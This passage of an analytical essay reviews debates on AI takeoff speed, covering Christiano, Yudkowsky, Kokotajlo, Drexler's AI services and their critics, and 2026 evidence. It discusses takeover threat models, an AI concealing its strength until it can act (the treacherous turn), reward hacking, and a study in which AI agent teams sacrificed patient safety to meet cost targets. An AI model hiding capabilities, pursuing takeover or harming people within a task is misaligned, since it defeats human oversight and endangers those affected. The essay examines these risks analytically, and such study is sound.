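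The results on harm can support opposite headlines as easily as Etzioni's could. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents held both views. On one version of the extinction question, the median answer was 5 percent, but some researchers gave very high figures, which raised the average to 16.2 percent.

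Only 15 percent of the researchers Grace contacted in 2023 replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she answered critics of the survey by noting that the invitation did not mention risk and that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. Researchers already very worried about AI risk are therefore unlikely to have produced the result. Her reply doesn't establish that 5 percent is an accurate forecast, and Grace describes such numbers as rough estimates that show the concern deserves serious investigation.

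At least one of the forecasts from 2023 already looks too cautious. The researchers expected most of 39 tasks to become feasible within ten years, but not solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems. Three years later, in November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. People who know a technology well can still be slow to see how fast it is improving, which is a reason to doubt the experts' reassuring forecasts about takeoff as well as their dates.

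Researchers still rely on the 2023 survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question and used the survey as the human benchmark. The models learned from human writing, so their answers are hardly independent of human opinion.

In 2015 Alexander wrote that both sides thought it idiotic to demand bans on AI research. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

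Lists of names have also returned, and they are longer. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. This is better evidence than the 2015 lists because all the signatories endorsed the same request and nobody had to interpret their old interviews. But they asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, and the number of signatures does not show how many of their colleagues read the statement and declined to sign.

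## Paul Christiano's case for a slow takeoff in 2018

Grace and her colleagues collected researchers' probabilities for a sudden takeoff, but not their reasons. Paul Christiano gave his reasons for doubting one in *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay from February 2018. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI, where he had helped develop the method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Like Hanson, he doubted that there would be sudden local jumps, but he thought the danger of a takeover was serious. He expected weaker AI to transform the economy before anyone could build an AI strong enough to take over.

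### Four years before one

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The four years must end before that one year starts, because otherwise any one-year doubling would meet the definition automatically.

World output has recently taken about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten. (Hanson had used fifteen.) Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19 percent a year. Here are two imaginary worlds that both start with an output of 100:

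| Year | Growth in world A | Output of A | Growth in world B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 20% | 139 | 4% | 110 |
| 4 | 30% | 180 | 5% | 116 |
| 5 | 50% | 270 | 10% | 127 |
| 6 | 100% | 541 | 100% | 255 |

World A passes because its output more than doubles, from 105 to 270, between the end of year 1 and the end of year 5, before it first doubles in a single year. World B fails because its output grows by only 24 percent over the same four years.

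"Slow" is a misleading name for the takeoff Christiano described. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the first one-year doubling begins six years after the start of the four-year doubling, and the formula reaches infinity two years later. Bostrom called a takeoff slow only if it lasted decades or centuries, so he would call most of Christiano's slow takeoffs moderate. Bostrom also measured from a later point, when a machine matches an ordinary adult, so the same takeoff would be even shorter by his measure. Christiano warned that the process would take only a few years and that people could easily mishandle it.

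He added that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner. Yudkowsky thought this was disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to arrive later too. Christiano's claim holds if "sooner" means further ahead of superintelligence, but not if it means an earlier calendar date.

### A slightly worse machine

Christiano's main argument has two premises: someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse AI would affect growth and military power almost as much. The world would therefore already be changing very fast when the stronger AI arrived, and its owner would face rivals who also had strong AI.

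He supported this by arguing that if someone could raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising $5 billion to train one that could merely transform the world. Its owner would earn enormous profits during those six months, and a sudden takeoff would require investors to pass them up.

Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section, then debated it online with Christiano in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He accepted the first premise in some sense but said the second did not follow from it. He argued that a forerunner with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the effect. For example, he said, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and 10 percent of its transactions.

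Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its climb from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, but everything in society changes in the year it climbs from 66 to 200. Even then, it would spend months near the average human level, reaching about 114 halfway through that year. Whether those months are long enough to matter depends on how quickly people can put the AI to work.

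The second premise is weaker, and events since 2018 support only part of it. Companies have earned a great deal from AI that was far from superintelligent, so the intermediate systems were useful. But Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion is less than a thousandth of world output, and an AI can be very profitable without coming close to doubling the economy in four years.

### The chimpanzee comparison

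Christiano thought the best argument against a slow takeoff was the comparison with chimpanzees that Yudkowsky had already used against Hanson. If a small change can make as much difference to an AI as one did to our ancestors, a machine could be nearly useless shortly before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill at technology or science, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful machines and will look for such changes. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would not have gone without one.

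Yudkowsky replied that evolution hadn't selected humans for building power stations either. It selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains also worked for nuclear physics. He concluded that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must make it capable in a huge number of areas at once, and that AI researchers might find a similar change. Richard Ngo examined Christiano's answer critically in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

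Christiano's answer works best if developers directly optimize the abilities that turn out to matter, but developers of language models mostly don't. They train a model to predict text, and many of its useful abilities appear as by-products. The writer Gwern made this objection in a discussion that Astral Codex Ten quotes. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, predicted text about as well as the trend suggested it would, but nobody could have used that trend to predict which new abilities it would have. Christiano responded that he was happy to predict gradual change in revenue, jobs or any benchmark people actually used, and that anyone who thought those were the wrong measures should propose another. This challenge was reasonable, but nobody can safely benchmark the ability that matters most in a takeover.

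### Thresholds

A related worry is that AI might cross a threshold of "universality", beyond which it can keep learning without limit. Christiano argued that if universality is so valuable, designers will accept a slow or expensive machine to get it early, so the first universal AI would be rather weak. Yudkowsky found this very plausible, but said it did not show that further progress would take years, because a project with an exciting result might immediately give its AI a hundred times more computing power.

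Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same disagreement about self-improvement. Christiano wrote that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky went back to his nuclear pile, where a tiny change in the design completely changes the result. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, it sets off a chain of about 1,000 neutrons and the reaction dies. At 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations.

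But the pile is a poor analogy for AI research, because people keep that research going whether or not AI contributes. Christiano expected AI to take over the research once it was about as fast as people were. If progress then doubled AI's abilities in a year, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three, so the whole series of doublings would take two years. He asked why AI would instead overtake people when its abilities were doubling in ten seconds.

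AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for a discontinuity in 2018. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the starting point is how rare large jumps are in any technology. The group had verified only about five that equalled more than ten years of earlier progress. It found none of the eleven arguments convincing, though it considered the question open. Some of its answers resemble Christiano's:

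| Reason to expect a jump | AI Impacts' answer |
|---|---|
| Each improvement in AI speeds up the next. | Feedback loops are common, and few grow fast enough for long enough to dominate the world. |
| Intelligence may come from one simple algorithm. | People have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. |
| Developers can copy a finished AI onto many computers at once. | The same is true of all software, and each copy usually replaces a slightly worse program. |
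| Slightly beating people may be worth far more than slightly trailing them. | People vary in skill, so machines overtake them at different times in different tasks. |

AI Impacts also considered whether steady technical progress might reach a threshold at which its value suddenly jumps. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second is a hundred times more useful than one that fires just below that speed. Manufacturers will then spend up to a hundred times as much to reach 500. The speed of guns may jump, but their value for money will not, because buyers pay so much more for the new gun.

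This clever argument assumes that the manufacturers know about the line. If nobody knew that 500 was special, nobody would spend extra to reach it, and whoever got there first would get the whole leap. Yudkowsky's most important objection to Christiano in 2021 was similar. He said much of technological history consists of "secrets", facts that someone could discover but that few people believe exist. The Wright brothers, for example, worked outside the areas where most of the money for transport was going.

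### What he took from Hanson

Astral Codex Ten calls Christiano the heir to Hanson's gradualism. He shared Hanson's view that innovation spreads across many firms, so a small project is unlikely to outgrow them all. But he disagreed with many of Hanson's detailed claims about complicated systems with many parts, and thought they distracted from the stronger argument. His case did not require AI to consist of thousands of modules or to be centuries away.

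Christiano's case has aged better than Robin Hanson's. General-purpose language models are evidence against Hanson's view that AI would be built from many separate modules, but they are consistent with Christiano's case because companies sold weak models before strong ones.

Christiano was also less certain than Hanson. Hanson put the chance of foom at much less than one percent, while Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. These estimates are for different events, since an economy can take off quickly without one project leading it, but they would justify very different amounts of preparation.

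### A lead of one year

AI Impacts wrote that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. Kokotajlo disputed this in September 2019. He accepted Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, but argued that one project might still be able to take over.

He pointed to how quickly military technology went out of date. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He thought Germany in 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910, so a lead of about thirty years would have been enough for world domination. If everything moves ten times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it moves a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months should be. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

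The table shows the leader's advantage if both projects grow at the same rate and the time gap between them stays constant. The last column uses a gap of seven weeks, the median time a model stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index in recent years.

| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a one-year lead | Advantage from a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.05 times | 1.01 times |
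| 4 years | 1.2 times | 1.02 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 3.1 times |

So a lead that hardly matters in an ordinary economy could become overwhelming without anybody making a sudden jump. But the calculation assumes that the gap stays at one year, and a few months later Kokotajlo decided that this assumption was his mistake. Suppose the leader has ten secret ideas and its rival finds ten ideas a year, so the rival needs a year to catch up. If general progress speeds up and the rival finds a hundred ideas a year, it catches up in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need a hundred secrets.

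A project's chance of gaining a decisive advantage depends on how much of the progress happens inside it. Kokotajlo still thought a company that did 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. Christiano replied that a company that hoarded its innovations would fall behind companies that traded theirs for chips, energy and other companies' private innovations. He agreed, however, that a major country might pull ahead and easily win a war. A government can tax the rest of the economy to fund a secret project, which would partly solve the problem of lost revenue Hanson had raised.

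### Prototypes and bets

When Christiano and Yudkowsky met in 2021, they spent much of the time looking for something they predicted differently. Yudkowsky rejected world output as a measure. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, partly because regulators would keep useful AI off the market. He suggested that a company might have the technology for true self-driving cars but not get permission to sell them before the world ended.

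He also expected an AI to hide its strength. It would wait while it could conceal only 95 percent of what it was doing, and act once it could conceal everything, so its behaviour may change suddenly even if its ability grows smoothly. This is the treacherous turn again, and Christiano's test offers little protection against it, because an AI that is holding back will contribute less to the economy than it could.

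Yudkowsky imagined the dangerous machine as a "weird prototype" at the edge of the industry. Christiano thought surprises like AlphaGo came from neglected areas, and that by the time AI was close to transforming the world, companies would be investing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars in every relevant area. He also thought that if a prototype could improve itself explosively in a day, one built years earlier should have been able to do it in a month.

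Some of their expectations can now be checked. Yudkowsky said that trillions in AI investment and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Large technology companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, which is much closer to what Christiano described. But growth has been faster than Christiano expected. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, might reach somewhat less than $10 million a year and then double annually. That would give at most about $320 million by 2026, less than 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue.

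Christiano also expected competitors to erode the profits of the chip designer Nvidia, and its shares to lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia instead became the most valuable company in the world. A leader can evidently keep a large advantage for years, even in a closely watched market.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually agreed to bet on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it about an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard that July. A reader who had trusted both men equally should then have favoured Yudkowsky by about two to one, but only on the speed of AI progress in mathematics. The bet did not test whether the world economy would double before AI became dangerous.

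### Faster progress in 2026

Progress has sped up since the debate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

In November OpenAI published figures for its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would have suggested a slowdown.

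If the faster pace lasted nine months, OpenAI made progress that would have taken a little over five years at the old rate, and ended about four and a half years ahead of the old trend. That is below the ten-year threshold AI Impacts used for a large discontinuity, and the gain built up over months, so it looks more like a steeper slope than a jump. Christiano had predicted a fairly sudden change of slope around the time AI's contribution to research overtook people's. AI labour may be part of the explanation, given OpenAI's figure of 3.1 AI workdays for each human workday, but the loss figures alone can't establish this.

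As Gwern's objection implies, ability can also jump while loss falls smoothly. The output test has barely begun, since world output is still growing by only a few percent a year, too slowly to double in four years. If AI soon made output double within a single year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition.

### Why slow can still be dangerous

In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano now sees a one in three chance that superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, unless development slows down. That same month he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, having just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that a US president who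 tried to stop them would be as powerless as one citizen trying to stop the US military.

Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) puts it at nearly 50 percent over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. If both figures are right, the risk in the second and third years must average about 25 percent a year.

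These warnings do not contradict the 2018 essay, because Christiano's test is about the order in which the economy speeds up, not whether people stay in control. If AI makes 3 percent of the important decisions in an economy and its share doubles every year, it makes 96 percent of them after five years without any break in the trend. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski safely. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all jobs, by economic value, to all of them, and it is significantly superhuman within another year.

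A slower takeoff lets people study weaker systems and gives governments some warning. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that slow takeoff probably leads to good outcomes more often, but is not clearly safer in every respect. With many strong AIs in use at once, a safe one has to compete with others whose makers took less care. Plans that depend on a stable world also become harder to carry out.

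The extra time is useful only if people can fix the problems they find. According to Patel, Christiano expects that better ways of grading models' answers in training will help for the next few generations, as will fixes for "reward hacks", in which a model scores well without doing what people wanted. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. He also wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and a company that saw its own models going wrong would no longer be able to slow down.

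## Eric Drexler's AI services of 2019

Christiano thought weaker AI would transform the world before anyone could build a machine strong enough to take it over. Eric Drexler, whose background was in nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone would need such a machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, meaning systems that perform tasks for a client. Together, these services could do everything people want from a superintelligence, including building new services, and agents would be just one of their many products.

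Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute. He had circulated its parts as online documents since December 2016, some of them in direct response to Bostrom's book. In *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence*, Scott Alexander was glad to find something new in the field, though he thought Drexler's claims all began to sound the same after a while.

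### Faster research without a self-improving machine

Drexler's main argument is short:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up every human task, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will automate and speed up all of AI research.

Drexler assumed the first step. A reader can reject that assumption, but Bostrom's argument also starts from a machine that can do roughly what people can.

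Drexler agreed with Bostrom that progress could become extremely fast, but disagreed about where it would happen. In Drexler's picture, one program searches for better network designs while others design chips or write benchmarks, and each helps improve the next version of the others. No program has to rewrite itself or be good at everything. The optimization power in Bostrom's growth relation would then come from the whole research system, but the equation would give the same explosive curve, so services offer no protection against a fast takeoff.

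AI services might offer control. Drexler pointed out that a system can be competent without continuing to learn, just as an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Developers can train a system, test it and release it in a fixed form, then use what users experience with it to build the next version.

Drexler's standard example of a safe service was translation. A superb translator might need to know a lot of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task is still to turn one text into another. He generalized the point with the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a superintelligent system can have a goal it finishes in a minute. Acquiring resources would only slow such a system down. He joked that well-optimized components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". That is a good reason not to expect idle scheming, but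 it is less reassuring if the developers have optimized the system for the wrong thing.

Drexler concluded that general agents "offer no compelling value", because anyone who wants a new ability can order a service that provides it. But he admitted that there was no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services would make agents easier to build. He expected somebody to build a general agent unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that by then superintelligent security services would be able to contain it. His argument about value also overlooks anyone who wants to seize power before those defences exist, and who therefore has a very good reason to build an agent quickly.

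### A factory built two ways

Suppose a company wants a battery factory running within two years. It could give the whole job to one agent, which draws up a plan, hires contractors, pays them from the project's bank account and changes the plan when something goes wrong. If the agent needs to know more chemistry, it improves itself.

With services, the managers describe what they want to a system, answer its questions about anything unclear, and get a specification. Several design systems propose layouts, and others look for faults in them. A model trained on people's reactions predicts what the neighbours will object to. After the managers choose a layout, each purchasing system gets one order and a spending limit, and monitoring systems compare the building with the drawings.

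| | One agent | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The agent pursues a working factory for two years. | Each service has a task that ends on delivery. The managers hold the overall goal. |
| Memory | The agent keeps the project's history itself. | Project files hold the history, and each service sees the part it needs. |
| Authority | The agent signs contracts and spends money. | The managers approve the plan, and services act within set limits. |
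| Improvement | The agent changes itself. | Developers build, test and install a better version. |

If the managers want to cancel the project after a year, an agent whose goal is to build the factory has a reason to stop them, but a purchasing system that has already delivered its steel does not.

Somebody still has to notice that a new layout makes last month's steel order useless. If the project involves 10,000 decisions and a manager spends ten minutes on each, checking them takes about ten months of full-time work. Drexler expected people to keep the strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed, and to leave fast tactical ones to machines. Checking 200 strategic decisions at an hour each takes only five weeks, but nobody then looks at the other 9,800, and a harmful plan can consist entirely of small steps. If the managers hand the coordination to another service, it will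 need a two-year goal, the full history and the power to give orders, which will make it very similar to the single agent.

### Two older objections, rebuilt

Drexler accepted that some services would be agents, but argued that useful ones could have short-term, limited goals. His argument therefore did not depend on Searle's and Brooks's claim that machines would have no will of their own. He also explained how people could get very capable work out of systems that want very little, which Pinker had not done when he remarked that being smart is not the same as wanting something.

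Drexler also denied that a group of capable systems must act as one. Bostrom had pointed out that an AI whose parts all serve the same goal can plot without risking betrayal. Drexler replied that services can compete for a job or criticize one another's proposals, and that a client who distrusts one can ask its competitor. He added that fixed systems would also have difficulty colluding because they cannot adapt or negotiate.

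Drexler also inherited an idea from Hanson, who thought innovation comes from many developers making many small improvements. Innovation inside Drexler's research system looks much the same. But he did not depend on the system having many owners, and he allowed that accelerating progress could concentrate AI in a few hands. One company might own all the services and use them to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The danger would then come from the people who ran it. Drexler wrote that his approach made the question of what AI might choose to do easier, and drew attention to what humans might choose to do with it. He listed criminals and addictive products among the risks. He also noted that organizations using AI services could seek resources as eagerly as Bostrom's agent, so the battery company may want to expand without limit even if none of its software has that goal.

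### Why agents might win anyway

Richard Ngo had discussed the idea with Drexler several times before publishing his objections on 12 January. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that services would probably replace people in most difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed. He expected problems later, because he thought powerful services were hard to make safe individually and weak ones were hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

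Part of his case was that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind and update it as he went. He could not see how to split that work between a service for understanding and a service for writing essays. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a related argument from the history of deep learning, where systems trained as a whole had beaten systems that people had divided into parts in both vision and language. Shah expected services to arrive first, but he expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

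Ngo also argued that people reuse the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so developing them separately for every service would be wasteful. Suppose each of 1,000 services needs the same general skills, which take 90 units of work to develop, and its own special skills, which take 10. Developing each service separately takes 100,000 units, while developing the general skills once and sharing them takes 10,090.

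This is a strong argument for general models but a weaker one for general agents. A company can run the same model as a thousand separate services, each with its own task and permissions, and Drexler defined a service by what it does, regardless of the model it runs on. Using the same model for every service does undermine his checks and balances, though, because a service that checks designs may miss the same faults as the service that produced them.

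Even if services came first, Ngo expected them to merge. A chief executive who could no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's way of carrying it out, would only slow the company down. Companies would remove such people and might give the combined system a goal like maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo also worried about an "overseer" service that assigns work to the rest. It would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, and if it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

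How soon this happens depends on how much human checking slows the work. Peter McCluskey considered a project to cure cancer in which people would approve each smaller goal before the services worked on it. He guessed that these approvals might delay a cure by hours or by months compared with using an agent. Few people would be tempted to use an agent to save hours, but there would be a strong humanitarian case for using one to save months.

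Ngo was less sure of his last point, that safety researchers should study agents even if services come first. Cutting a 50 percent risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5 percent risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. Work on agents is therefore the better choice if agents are much more dangerous than services and the work is about equally hard. Work on services would be better if researchers could test services now but could only theorize about agents.

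### Hanson on lumpy services and disloyal agents

Hanson was more sympathetic. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he noted that he had argued against lumpy innovation, while Drexler was arguing against lumpy tasks, which are tasks so broad that dividing them would be very wasteful. Whether AI comes as services or as a few giant agents depends on how many such tasks there are.

He compared this with the size of firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few huge monopolies, and most scholars now think they were wrong, even about unregulated markets. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a useful contract is hard to write. Otherwise it does better to buy it. Hanson complained that people worried about AI treated the history of business and software as irrelevant. If large AI providers were the danger, he wrote,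 governments should stop encouraging large technology firms through policies such as taxing exchanges between firms but not within them.

The comparison helps sort the examples. Writing Ngo's essay takes constant coordination, so one system should do it, while the battery company can easily buy steel under a contract. But large firms are inefficient partly because people communicate slowly and are hard to supervise. Copies of one AI model may have these problems to a lesser degree, so the natural size of an AI "firm" could be much larger.

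In a second post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson answered Christiano, who had described how people could gradually lose control of AI. Christiano feared that AI would become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints to the police, and that these would drift away from what people wanted. He also feared that systems that seek influence might become entrenched. Hanson treated this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone (the principal) pays an agent to act for them but cannot see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can then keep some of the benefit as "agency rent".

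Hanson thought it plausible that such losses grow in proportion to what the AI produces. If AI produces 100 and the principal loses 10, an AI that produces 200 costs the principal 20 and still leaves 180. People would end up worse off only if the losses grew faster than the gains, and he knew of no research that predicted this. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest losses. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and argued that the monarch would not obviously be better off with stupid ones.

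Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and concluded that the literature's findings don't transfer easily. Its models rarely cover agents more intelligent than their principals, and small changes in the assumptions can change the results. Hanson's own summary of the research also gives some cause for concern, because he wrote that agency problems get harder when agents can hide information and coordinate easily. Copies of one AI model might do both very well, whereas the young monarch's advisers have to worry about rivals as clever as they are. People would need something similar to restrain their AIs, and Drexler's competing services are one proposal for providing it.

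### General models against specialists

By 2026 companies had built general-purpose models first and were using them for a very wide range of tasks. Ngo had suggested instead that services might come first, because deep learning would imitate experts, such as lawyers, without learning to reason generally. Shah's point about systems trained as a whole has proved more accurate than Drexler's expectation that developers would mostly combine specialized systems.

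Protein design gives a direct comparison. In November OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that its general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The figures below are from Ifeng Tech's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Protein Structures Independently* (2026) and oaoage's *OpenAI Designs Proteins with GPT-6* (2026):

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
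|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed structural element (computer test) | 43.7 percent | RFdiffusion, 27.8 percent |
| Design a protein with a requested overall fold (computer test) | 18.9 percent | Proteina, 17.1 percent |
| Fit a small molecule to a protein (computer test) | 93 percent | DiffDock-L, 50 percent |
| Design small proteins that bind to a target (laboratory test) | 10.9 percent | RFdiffusion, 19 percent |

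The 43.7 percent came from an unreleased model, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs bound to their targets, but 18 of those 35 were for one of the five targets. RFdiffusion's 19 percent comes from its own original paper, so the two were not tested under the same conditions.

These results count against Drexler's view that specialised models have a lasting advantage. They are much weaker evidence about his view of goals, since designing a protein on request is a bounded task whichever model does it. The laboratory work also resembled his factory, because specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and helped choose which candidates to test.

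Drexler's claim that agents offer no compelling value seems to have held up less well. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a move from models that produce text and images to agents that browse the internet, carry out complex tasks and serve as assistants and virtual coworkers. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can work directly in specialist scientific software, so a general agent now operates the specialised tools. Drexler could fairly answer that he meant agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals of their own, while customers are mostly buying help with tasks they have chosen. But an agent can do harm within such a task, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it was meant to retrieve data from a simulated network.

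Drexler was closest to right about research. Large numbers of AI agents already work alongside human researchers at OpenAI, and this did not require one machine that rewrites itself.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested something close to Drexler's division of labour in *Aligning AI Teams*. A manager agent split a programming job into eight parts and gave each to a coder agent, all running on the same Claude model. The researchers compared the team's product with what one agent built alone.

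In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, even if the program never treated anyone by mistake.

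Teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught about 16 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's, a gap of 59 percentage points. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models did 12 to 17 points worse in teams. The study therefore gives no simple answer to Hanson's question of whether smarter agents serve people worse.

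Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it if they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis job, and less on the news job.

This supports Drexler's claim that a group of AI systems is not equivalent to one agent. But here the difference made the group less safe, because each coder kept to its bounded task and the harm fell outside every task. Drexler had also predicted that services would often interact in perverse ways. His critics had worried that a collection of services would start to behave like a single agent with a dangerous goal, but these teams failed because no member took charge of their shared goal of protecting patients.

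Drexler relied heavily on systems reviewing and criticizing each other's work. In these experiments, review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The experiments were not an entirely fair test of his idea, because he wanted diverse and independent critics, and these reviewers were copies of the model whose work they were checking.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down what safety required of the whole system and for one coder to become the safety lead, with permission to change any file. In a separate test on consulting proposals, an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command had a similar effect with Claude Opus 4.1, the model that had shown a clear gap there. These leads resemble a small version of the overseer Ngo worried about, since they have a broad goal and authority over everyone else's work. But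 their power ended with the project and extended only to a shared folder or a written proposal. A safety lead in a real factory would need the power to stop construction and cancel contracts, and somebody would have to check the lead.

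## What proponents answered, conceded and ignored

Bostrom seldom replied to his critics himself. MIRI's staff answered Davis, Searle, Brooks and Ceglowski, and bloggers and readers wrote many of the other replies. The reader who wrote *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments* had "very little connection" with MIRI or Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and did not claim to represent either. Such people can defend Bostrom's argument but cannot concede a point on his behalf, so it is harder to say what the proponents conceded as a group than what any one of them conceded.

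### What Bostrom said afterwards

In an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Bostrom said that if people were not extremely careful in specifying an AI's goal, the AI would wipe out humanity as a side effect of maximizing that goal. His answer corrects the misreading, common in 2014, that the argument needs a malicious machine. Ford asked why a superintelligence would not simply change its goals, as people do. Bostrom replied that it could, but would judge any change by its existing goals. That answers Ford's question, but not Goertzel's more serious doubt about whether the process that produces a superintelligence would leave it with one fixed goal.

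Two of Bostrom's later papers responded to critics more directly. His paper on openness addressed Musk's case for giving AI to many people, and the policy paper with Dafoe and Flynn supplied some of what Brundage had found missing. Neither paper withdrew any part of the original argument. Bostrom's institute also posted Brundage's review on its website. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview about the book, Bostrom said he wanted AI developers and safety researchers to be one community.

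Bostrom then moved on to other subjects. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he argued that some future invention might make it easy for small groups to devastate civilization, a danger that doesn't depend on a superintelligent machine. Greenberg's podcast interview with him, *The path to utopia* (2024), covered, among other things, what people would do with their lives if AIs took over all labour. In recent years he has also said that worry about AI might go too far and stop people from ever building AGI, which he thought would be tragic.

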